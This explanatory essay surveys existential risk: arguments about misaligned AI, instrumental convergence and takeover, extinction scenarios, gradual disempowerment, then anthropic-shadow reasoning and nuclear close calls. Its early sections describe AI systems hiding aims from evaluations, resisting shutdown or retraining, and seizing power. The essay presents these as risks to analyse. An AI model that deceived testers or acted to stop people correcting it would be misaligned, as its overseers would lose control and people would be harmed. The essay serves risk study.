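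MIRI divides the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt that goal, which MIRI considers the more basic problem. Its main example is human evolution, which favored people who passed on their genes but did not make them care only about that. People acquired a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until junk food appeared. Training could similarly give an AI a goal that produces the behavior its developers want during training but different behavior later, when the system has more power.

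Nothing in evolution could detect and correct this mistake, but developers can test an AI thousands of times and retrain it. MIRI accepts that modern training is much less random than natural selection. But tests measure behavior, and a capable enough system might recognize a test and behave well until it was over. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions, and it did not reveal them during evaluations. Because the researchers planted the instructions, the experiment shows that a hidden aim can survive testing, but not that one will arise by accident.

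Passing a test is still some evidence of good aims. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to be misaligned or safe, and that a thorough evaluation would expose a misaligned system half the time. If the system passes one evaluation, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 50% to 33%. This evidence becomes weaker as misaligned systems get better at hiding their aims. If evaluations never exposed them, the probability would stay at 50% however many tests the system passed.

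MIRI also argues that developers would have to succeed on the first critical try, because some problems will not appear until a system is powerful enough for a failure to be fatal. This is more plausible if AI improves suddenly than if it improves gradually, since gradual progress could allow developers to find and fix problems in each generation of systems before building the next, provided they take the time.

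### Why many goals could lead to the same conflict

Bostrom (2012) put forward two theses that support the fourth premise. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such agents to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

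A superintelligence would be more likely to achieve almost any goal if it kept running, kept that goal, and had more energy and computers. People could interfere by switching it off, retraining it, or building a second superintelligence that would compete for the same resources. The system would therefore have reason to take away people's power to do these things even if, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it was indifferent to people rather than malicious.

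Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects that writers have defined the idea so loosely that it may predict nothing, and that armchair predictions of this kind have a poor record. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because the claim that "most goals" are dangerous means little without a way to count goals. Developers also do not pick goals at random. Most possible strings of letters are nonsense, but writers still produce sentences. If training reliably selected safe goals, it would not matter that most other goals were dangerous, so the fourth premise depends heavily on the third.

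It also matters whether a system's goals can be fully satisfied. A system that only has to book a flight has little use for more resources once it has done so. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have a very large number of strange preferences, some of them open-ended, meaning that no amount of resources would fully satisfy them. Suppose each preference has a 1% chance of being open-ended. If the preferences are independent, the probability that at least one is open-ended is about 10% with 10 preferences and 63% with 100. They might not be independent, since the same training produces all of them. A developer who learned how to prevent one open-ended preference might then be able to prevent the rest.

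Even a system with an open-ended goal would not necessarily fight for power. If it was likely to lose, it might achieve more by cooperating with people. MIRI accepts that a system less intelligent than humans might be only a nuisance.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

A beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the fifth premise in a similar way. They think humans would lose to a superintelligence, although nobody can know exactly how.

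Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined this premise by asking whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Their starting hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. Vermeer describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

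Like most analysts of nuclear war, the team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,000, it would have to kill all but one person in a million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, but an AI might make the whole planet uninhabitable if it could get much more powerful greenhouse gases produced on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

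Vermeer lists four things an AI would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. He considers this combination very difficult but possible, and thinks someone might even create such an AI unintentionally. This conclusion is more worrying than the team's original hypothesis.

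*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods the team examined. This may be right, but nobody can assess methods nobody has thought of. A better point is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to bring about extinction.

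However, Germany needed far more power to conquer the Netherlands than it took to kill the people who died in Rotterdam. It already had a large army there and could credibly threaten to destroy more cities. An AI would need comparable power before anyone surrendered to it. Still, the reply shows that the physical difficulty of killing eight billion people quickly is not a reliable measure of safety. RAND deliberately excluded societal collapse from its question, but a permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

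Vermeer and the MIRI researchers also disagree about whether an AI would have to aim at extinction. Vermeer thinks none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could die as a side effect of an AI pursuing something else. Humans have wiped out many species without trying to, mostly by taking over their habitats. A superintelligence that needed ever more land and energy might do the same to humans, but it would first have to gain control of a lot of industry.

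### Whether institutions would slow it down

This need for industry makes the pace of AI's effects important. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit how fast AI transforms society, more than technical progress will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Those technologies changed the world without acting as a separate species with its own plans. They and Bommasani take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not think that a very capable system could easily overcome every obstacle. They note that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics assume it could, as do the industry's most enthusiastic executives.

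If they are right, the fifth premise becomes less likely, because an AI could not turn intelligence into control of factories, power stations and armies overnight. People would first have to build the machines, connect them and trust the system to run them. These delays would give governments more chances to notice a problem and respond.

But not all of these obstacles would stop a misaligned AI. Regulations and professional standards slow organizations that follow them, but do much less to slow an AI that breaks into computers or pays people to do jobs whose purpose they do not understand. Building a power station takes time whether or not the builder obeys the law. But an AI that could hide its aims might let people build what it needed over many years, and the slow pace would protect them only if they were watching for the right problem.

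### Deliberate misuse

Solving misalignment would not remove all the risk from AI, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey someone who wanted to kill billions of people. AI also bears on Bostrom's worry about weapons that small groups could make. Such groups have usually lacked the expertise to carry out their plans, and AI could supply some of it.

Tsimerman had written about this danger before leaving mathematics. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They group these by whether the killing was intended and, if so, by whom.

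| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy stops producing food for people |
| States | Automated armies respond to each other's attacks until a border dispute becomes a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with its government releases a pathogen, and its plan to bargain with the vaccine fails |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations and then carry it out |
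| AI systems | AI systems seize power, build an economy that needs no people, and use people as raw material |

An event can count as intentional even if nobody wanted everyone to die. In the example involving states, each government intends only to hit its enemies. Critch and Tsimerman borrow this rule from criminal law, which applies a killer's intent to murder one person to others who die in the attack. The categories cover every possible omnicide, but they leave out some other existential catastrophes, such as extinction through falling birth rates and a future in which people survive without any power.

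Different precautions would work against different threats in the table. Better training methods could prevent an AI from seizing power but would not stop the terrorists. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying on alignment and on keeping models out of the wrong hands. Vermeer similarly recommends better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons. These measures would be useful against an attack planned by a human or an AI, and against a disaster that nobody planned.

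### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to do what people want. In the extreme case, the economy would stop feeding people. People could also lose influence over politics and culture, and losing it in one area could make it harder to keep in the others.

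In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Survivors of such a collapse might rebuild, but recovering from gradual disempowerment might be harder because a flourishing machine economy would already be using the land and resources people needed.

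Critch and Tsimerman illustrate this danger with a story. It begins in 2026, when language models take over most business correspondence because they are more patient and intelligent than human staff. Robots become common the following year. Many people come to see them as friends, and by 2029 some courts and legislatures have given them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which manage the economy well. Some countries then allow AI systems to hold office.

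In the story, robots with legal rights join the workforce from 2030. They soon do almost all paid work and become the main customers for one another's products. People become a minority of both voters and consumers. Landowners cover farmland with solar panels because they earn more than crops, and pollution that does not affect machines increases. Robots kill some violent protesters, but most people starve or die of other side effects, though nobody set out to kill humanity.

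If an existential catastrophe is defined by lost potential, it happens well before the famine, when people permanently lose the ability to change course. This is perhaps in the early 2030s, while shops are still full and many people are better off than ever, so someone watching only for deaths would notice it too late.

The dates are not a forecast, and the argument does not depend on them. Its most doubtful step is giving robots votes and property, since factories can produce new citizens much faster than families can. A country could refuse, but the story becomes more plausible if refusing would leave it so far behind others, economically or militarily, that its government felt forced to follow.

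Slow institutions would help here by giving voters time to object before they lost their majority. But Kapoor and colleagues' argument that institutions set the pace is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment than about a sudden takeover, because gradual disempowerment works through institutions and can happen slowly. Laws that keep a human in every important office might not prevent it either. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, human politicians formally remain in charge at first, but they have practically promised to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend.

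## What a record of survival shows about the risk

A species that faced a high risk of extinction every year would probably die out quickly, so one that has lasted a long time probably faced a low risk. This reasoning can put an upper limit on a risk even if the disaster has never happened. But a short record gives only a loose limit. Some researchers also argue that people cannot learn much from the absence of a disaster that would have prevented them from existing.

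### A limit on natural extinction

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated the risk of human extinction from natural causes using how long humans have survived all natural hazards together. This method includes hazards that nobody has discovered, which would be left out if researchers added up the probabilities of known hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years.

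Their model assumes that the extinction rate, written *μ*, is constant. The probability of surviving *t* years is then

probability of survival = e^(−*μt*)

where e is about 2.718. When the rate is small, it is almost equal to the annual risk, and the formula gives nearly the same answer as compounding year by year. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. At 1 in a million a year, it is e^(−0.2), or 82%. Human survival therefore favors the lower rate by about 400 million to 1.

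Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared each extinction rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival until now would have been almost certain. At 1 in 87,000 a year, survival would have been a tenth as likely, so they have modest confidence that the true rate is lower. At 1 in 14,000, it would have been a millionth as likely, so they are nearly certain that the true rate is lower than that. The limits become stricter if the record starts earlier.

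| Start of the record | Length in years | Limit with modest confidence | Limit with near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

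A limit of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.1% a century, far below Ord's estimate of one in six for existential risk from all causes.

Other evidence is consistent with these limits. According to the highest estimate the researchers cite, a typical mammal species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen about once every 17,000 years, but they do not usually threaten our species. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

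The limits cover only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, so they do not apply to nuclear weapons or other new technologies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with Kennedy's remark about the Cuban Missile Crisis. If the chance of nuclear war in 1962 was one in three, and one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity, the extinction risk that year was 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest limit.

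The old record is still of some use for hazards that are partly natural. Given the limit of 1 in 14,000, anyone who says that natural diseases now carry a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction has to explain how modern conditions such as air travel have made those diseases at least 14 times as dangerous to the species as they used to be.

### Seventy-one years without a nuclear war

The same method works for nuclear war, but the record is much shorter. By the end of 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs, and in the 71 years from then to 2026 no two nuclear-armed countries have fought a nuclear war. If the annual risk was *p*, the probability of 71 years without such a war is (1 − *p*)^71.

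| Annual risk of nuclear war | Probability of 71 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 3% | 11.5% |
| 4.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.06% |

Statisticians often set an upper limit on the annual risk at the level where the record would have only a 5% probability. Here that limit is about 4%. Dividing 3 by the number of years without the event is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

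This is a very loose limit. At 4% a year, the probability of at least one nuclear war in the next century would be 98%. The 2013 study that Beard and Bronson mention implies a risk of 1.4% a year, which is well within the limit. A world with that risk would have a 37% chance of getting through 71 years without a nuclear war. The peaceful record is therefore consistent with the view that nuclear deterrence is reliable, but also with the expectation of a war within a lifetime.

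The limit also does not mean there is a 95% probability that the risk is below 4%. To reach that kind of conclusion, a person has to start with credences and update them. Suppose someone starts with equal credence in annual risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. After 71 years without a war, those credences become about 65.5%, 34.5% and 0.04%. The record almost eliminates the highest risk, but favors 0.1% over 1% by less than 2 to 1. This person's probability of a war in the next year falls from 3.7% to 0.4%.

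The answer depends on the starting credences. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treats every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start, and puts the risk of nuclear war in the next year at 1 in 73, or 1.4%. But this means starting with 50% credence that nuclear war is more likely than not in any given year, which hardly anyone would accept. The choice between these two starting points changes the answer more than threefold, and the record can't show which is right.

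Seventy-one peaceful years are also evidence only of the average risk over that period, and the coming years may be more or less dangerous. Bringing the 95% limit down to 0.1% a year by waiting would take about 3,000 years without a war. Some researchers therefore use other kinds of evidence. The engineer Martin Hellman, for example, based his estimate of the risk on the steps that could lead to a war.

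### The objection that observers always find a past they survived

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) challenged the use of survival records to estimate the risk of disasters that would leave nobody to observe them. They considered cosmic disasters such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not by itself show that such disasters are rare, because anyone who looks at the record must live in a place that has not yet been destroyed. Even if disasters typically sterilized a region of space every 10,000 years, observers would still find that their own region had escaped.

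A record of survival is subject to an observation selection effect, because people can only observe a history that allowed them to exist. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to get around this by using the age of the Earth. If disasters were frequent, few regions would last long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded from this that disasters which permanently sterilize a planet happen less than about once every billion years.

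Tegmark and Bostrom said that this limit does not generally apply to disasters that people cause. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objected that it does not cover all natural disasters either, because the argument works only for those that would also have prevented the Earth from forming. Hostile robots from another civilization, one of the dangers on their list, would presumably be more interested in planets that had already formed.

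*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the objection to asteroids, supervolcanoes and other hazards that might or might not kill everyone. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could find in their own history, because nobody would have survived them. For example, no one will ever discover that an asteroid 100 km across hit the Earth within the last million years. The paper argues that risk estimates based on past frequencies will therefore be too low.

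Its main example is a supervolcanic eruption with a 0.5 chance of happening in a given period and a 0.1 chance that humans survive if it does. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The real chance of an eruption is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

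The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If nobody can survive it, every surviving planet has a history without one, however high the risk was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history for disasters that would certainly kill everyone. They accept that other evidence can help. For example, astronomers can look for exploding stars in distant galaxies, where an explosion would not have prevented anyone on Earth from existing.

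Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limits against this objection. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or writing, before they could study their own past. If this step could happen by chance at any time, the limit of 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 becomes about 1 in 12,000. These corrections are small because, with a very high extinction rate, the few populations that reached science would have done so unusually quickly and would find only a short record of survival.

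The correction becomes large only if science always takes a fixed and very long time to develop, because then anyone able to study the record would find a long one. The researchers thought such a long, fixed timescale implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behavior became widespread in Europe.

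### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. In his first case, Supervolcano, a volcano may erupt before each generation. People know the chance of surviving an eruption but not the chance that one will occur. Jack, in the thousandth generation, finds that eruptions preceded 400 of the generations and that none was fatal. Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that the chance of an eruption is about 40%, and he defends this by starting with a coin and changing one feature at a time.

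Jacob wants to know how often his coin lands heads. He flips it 1,000 times, gets 400 heads, and reasonably concludes that the chance of heads is about 40%.

In Barking Dog, Jacob's dog Gemma is in the room and has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads. Jacob gets 400 heads and Gemma never barks. If Jacob had not been counting, her silence would have been a clue that there were few heads. But he knows there were exactly 400, and given that number, her silence is equally likely whether the coin is fair or biased, so he should still estimate 40%.

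In The Martians, Jill lives safely on Mars and studies the history of Earth. An eruption corresponds to a head, and a fatal eruption corresponds to a bark. Jill learns that there were 400 eruptions, none of them fatal. Like Jacob, she should estimate 40%. Her own survival cannot create a selection effect, because she would have been alive to see the ruins if life on Earth had ended.

Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past and Jack could not. Thomas argues that this difference does not matter, because they can share all the evidence about the volcano. Both know how many eruptions there were, how dangerous each one was, and that they are both alive. They then differ only in that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Those facts are equally likely at any eruption rate, so Jack should give the same estimate as Jill.

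The general principle is that a person's beliefs should depend on the evidence they have. It makes no difference in itself that they could not have had other evidence. Thomas illustrates this with Sarah, who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish. She learns little about small fish from her catch, because they would have slipped through. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond contains no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. The conditions that limit a person's observations can therefore be evidence themselves. In Jack's case they are, because life is much more likely to last a thousand generations if eruptions are rare.

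The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal. Jack then finds no eruptions in the past, and Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that the chance of an eruption is close to zero. Thomas compares this with a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. The chance of heads is probably slightly above zero, but that is unrelated to anyone's survival.

### Two treatments of the same evidence

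A smaller example shows how the two sides can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose people have lived through ten periods and found evidence of one eruption. They know the chance of surviving an eruption is 0.1 and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 0.5 or 0.05.

If the chance of an eruption in each period is 0.5, the probability of exactly one eruption in ten periods is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5^9, or about 0.98%. Multiplying by the 0.1 chance of surviving it gives 0.098%. If the chance of an eruption is 0.05, the same calculation gives 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 × 0.1, or about 3.15%. Surviving ten periods with exactly one eruption is therefore evidence for the lower rate by 32 to 1.

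Now suppose that people treat their survival as given and ask only how likely they were to find one eruption. The chance of surviving one period is 0.55 at the high rate and 0.955 at the low rate, so the chance of surviving ten periods is 0.25% and 63%, respectively. Dividing the earlier results by these numbers gives a 38.6% chance of finding one eruption at the high rate and 5% at the low rate, so the evidence now favors the high rate by about 8 to 1.

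| Evidence | Probability at the high rate (0.5) | Probability at the low rate (0.05) | What it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all ten periods | 0.25% | 63% | Low rate, 249 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that people survived | 38.6% | 5% | High rate, 7.7 to 1 |
| There was one eruption and people survived | 0.098% | 3.15% | Low rate, 32 to 1 |

The last row combines the first two, since 249 divided by 7.7 is about 32. Thomas defends this treatment, though he agrees that the second row, the source of the factor of 5.5, is correct but incomplete. If people already knew that the eruption chance was 0.5, they should expect survivors to find an eruption in only about 1 period in 11. But people who do not know the chance must also consider how unlikely they were to survive at the high rate. Thomas compares leaving this out to reading a medical test without considering how rare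 the disease is.

Ćirković and colleagues appear to defend the second row when they say that the true probability is 5.5 times the initial estimate. Their position is unclear, however, because their more general formula for a series of disasters does include the probability of survival. Under that formula, the estimate of the eruption rate is the same as it would be for an ordinary coin.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction also treats as given that humans became able to study their past. Thomas replies that this fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Once he includes it, their original, uncorrected limits return. He makes the same objection to Tegmark and Bostrom. They conclude with 95% confidence that sterilizing disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years. Using all the evidence in their model, he gets a stricter limit of once every 4.5 billion years.

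Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already made a similar argument, using a sky that might turn green instead of the barking dog. He also proposed a test of what survivors should do. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and survives. The player must then play again and may change guns.

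A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, because their survival depends on picking the safer gun at the start. A player who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they must face the dangerous gun once. The player therefore has a reason to keep the same gun, which they would not have if survival were no evidence. Jonas Moss, who had argued in the comments for treating survival as given, changed his mind after considering this example.

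This is the best reason to side with Thomas. Risk estimates are supposed to help people make decisions, and people who ignore the evidence their own survival provides make decisions that are more likely to kill them.

### Where theories of self-locating belief matter

One step in Thomas's argument is more open to dispute. Gemma's barking doesn't change the number of people in the world, whereas an eruption that ends life on Earth reduces the number who will ever live. Some philosophers think this difference matters because a person should reason about their own place among all the people who ever exist. Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is.

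*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (Taylor, 2023) gives a simple version of the doomsday argument. Suppose a total of a billion humans and a total of a trillion are equally likely, and you discover that you are human number 45,639,104. If you reason as if you were a random member of whichever population exists, you had a 1 in a billion chance of getting that number in the small population and a 1 in a trillion chance in the large one. You should then favor the small population by 1,000 to 1, which means that humanity will probably end fairly soon.

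Philosophers call this way of reasoning the self-sampling assumption. The main alternative is the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence that many people exist. It favors the larger population by 1,000 to 1 before you learn your number, which cancels the effect of learning it and returns the probabilities to 50% each. But it also has the strange implication that a person who accepted it could be almost certain, without doing any experiment, that the universe contains vastly more people than a rival theory predicts.

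*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of the doomsday argument to conclude that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2%. It also argues that giving more weight to universes with larger populations does not avoid this conclusion. The estimate depends on a theory of how people should reason about their place in history, and uses no evidence about weapons, diseases or governments. Anyone who combines it with other estimates should first be confident in that theory.

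The anthropic shadow is easy to confuse with the doomsday argument, because the first would make past survival less reassuring and the second makes the future look short. Taylor distinguishes them with an example in which the chance that the Cold War would end humanity was either 99% or 10%, with each equally likely. As many people live before the war as would live after it if humanity survived. For someone alive afterwards, both the self-sampling and the self-indication assumption favor the lower risk by 90 to 1, because survival had a 90% chance in one case and 1% in the other, so neither assumption produces an anthropic shadow here.

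Thomas does not need to choose between the two theories. He thinks that once people know who they are, they should match their credences to the known chances in ordinary situations. If a coin has a known 50% chance of heads, their credence in heads should be 50%, even if heads would lead to more people being born. He cares much less about what someone should believe if they have no idea who, where or when they are. People who accept the doomsday argument may reject the principle of matching credences to known chances, but their objection would apply equally to Jill on Mars, so it would not show that Jack is in a worse position to judge the risk because he could have died.

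Two other recent papers support parts of his view. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues that selection effects involving observers work like any other uncertainty about how a sample was selected. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) recommends using all of one's evidence while recognizing that it could have been different. The paper finds that its conclusions do not depend on which group of observers a person compares themselves with, as long as the group is large enough.

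### Replies to Thomas

Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and readers there tried to find exceptions to it. Will Howard proposed a game in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back. Jack dies if a ball is red, but Jill can safely watch red balls appear in the early rounds. Eventually both must choose between a fixed 10% risk of death and one more draw, in which a red ball would kill Jill too.

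Howard raised an objection that he later withdrew after simulating the game. He pointed out that Jack will reach this choice only if he has never seen a red ball, so he will always think the jar is safe, even if 20% of the balls are red. This seemed to show that Jack should distrust his record. Jack is sometimes wrong, but most players who reach the choice are right to trust their record, because a player is much more likely to survive many draws from a safe jar than from a dangerous one.

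Lukas Finnveden found a more durable exception. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is either 50% or 10%, with equal probability, and life can last at most two years. Under ordinary reasoning, surviving the first year lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. The self-sampling assumption gives the same answer if there is only one planet. With two planets that share the same unknown risk, the assumption gives about 38.5%, so survival is slightly less reassuring. Another commenter, Trammell, explained the difference as a remnant of the doomsday argument, and Finnveden found this convincing.

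A large anthropic shadow would require a further assumption about the reference class, the group from which people should imagine themselves randomly drawn. If there are many planets, and the group includes only people at the same stage of their planet's history, then such people exist somewhere whether the risk is high or low, and all have survived so far. Belonging to the group is therefore no evidence that the risk is low.

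Crisford had identified the same two conditions, many planets and a very narrow reference class. He thought the second was a serious weakness, since it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for an alien civilization. He also noted that Bostrom, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, had rejected the doomsday argument because its conclusion depends on a particular choice of reference class. The same objection would count against the shadow. Finnveden called the narrow class "kind of wild", and Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for it.

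The writer Scott Alexander asked how Thomas's view fits with the usual explanation of why the Earth is suitable for life. Most planets are not suitable, but observers can live only on those that are, so it is unsurprising that we live on one. Trammell answered that this selection effect is real but concerns other planets. A long history of life is good evidence that the Earth is safe but poor evidence that a typical planet is. Tegmark and Bostrom's warning is more persuasive about the average region of space than about our own.

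### Many worlds and nuclear war

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* (2022), an essay by a philosophy student, tries to apply the many-planets argument to the Cold War by assuming that there are many parallel worlds with different histories. It treats four nuclear close calls as coin flips, which gives a 6.25% chance of getting through all four. Allowing for other dangers, it supposes that 95% of worlds had a global nuclear catastrophe before 2020 and that each catastrophe reduced that world's population by 95%.

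Most people would then live in worlds that escaped, because the others would be nearly empty. The author concludes that a peaceful history cannot show that the risk was low. The author is about 90% sure that the existence of many worlds would have this effect, but only about 60% sure that most worlds with nuclear deterrence really have suffered a catastrophe.

By the essay's numbers, a peaceful record would still be some evidence of safety. If a catastrophe happened in 95% of worlds, then out of every 100 worlds, 5 have a full population and the other 95 together have as many people as 4.75 full worlds. About 51% of people living in the 2020s would find no catastrophe in their past. If it happened in only 5% of worlds, 99.7% would find none. A peaceful history therefore favors the lower risk by about 2 to 1. Without the many-worlds argument, the ratio would be 19 to 1, because 95% of worlds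 would be peaceful in one case and 5% in the other.

The reduction from 19 to 2 depends on comparing oneself only with people alive in the 2020s. If the comparison also includes the roughly 100 billion people who lived in each world before nuclear weapons, the peaceful record favors the lower risk by about 18 to 1. The essay discusses this wider group but argues that finding oneself in the 2020s rather than in 1820 would not be very surprising. Even if that is true, a low risk still makes a peaceful 2020s much more likely.

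The argument also requires the risk to be about the same in every world. If half the worlds were dangerous and half were safe, 95 safe worlds would have escaped for every 5 dangerous ones that did. A person with a peaceful history would have good reason to think they lived in a safe world, even if they compared themselves only with people in the 2020s.

Whether such worlds exist is also uncertain. The best-known scientific proposal that includes them is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history divides into branches with different weights. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) discusses the objection that the existence of a branch with a very low weight does not explain why we find ourselves in it. If the weights work like ordinary probabilities, finding ourselves in a peaceful branch with a weight of 5% is as surprising as a peaceful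 outcome with a 5% chance in a single world.

Finally, a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record it and rebuild. Taylor reports Michael Vassar's argument that this counts against the anthropic shadow. If nuclear wars were very likely and populations recovered afterwards, most people would eventually live in societies that had already been through one. They would find evidence of mass deaths in their past. We find no such evidence in ours, which is a further reason to doubt that the risk was extremely high.

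## Close calls with nuclear weapons and in laboratories

Seventy-one years without a nuclear war are consistent with very different levels of risk, so researchers also study the times when a war might have begun. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has landed tails, but knowing whether the coin ever teetered on its edge first would help in estimating the risk.

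A frightening incident may not have come close to catastrophe. To judge how close it came, an investigator has to find out what happened, what else would have had to go wrong, and what prevented it. Testimony can be unreliable, because witnesses may not have been in the room, may have spoken decades later, or may have had reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. It is also easy to overlook the further failures that a catastrophe would have required. If three more things had to go wrong, and each had a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000.

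In January 1961, a US bomber lost a wing and dropped two nuclear bombs near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed, according to *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018). The accident came very close to causing a nuclear explosion but much less close to starting a nuclear war, since the bomb was American and nobody was attacking. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) thinks that in most cases an accidental explosion would probably not have led to a nuclear exchange.

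### Submarine B-59

The Cuban Missile Crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Several of the most dangerous incidents happened the day before.

Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, and the US Navy did not know that they carried nuclear torpedoes. Sources disagree about how many each submarine had. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) report three in *Too Close for Comfort*, published by the London institute Chatham House, while the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports one. An earlier National Security Archive posting (2012) describes spoken instructions to the captains to use nuclear torpedoes if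 an American attack broke open the hull. Sources also disagree about whether the crews could fire them without a direct order from Moscow.

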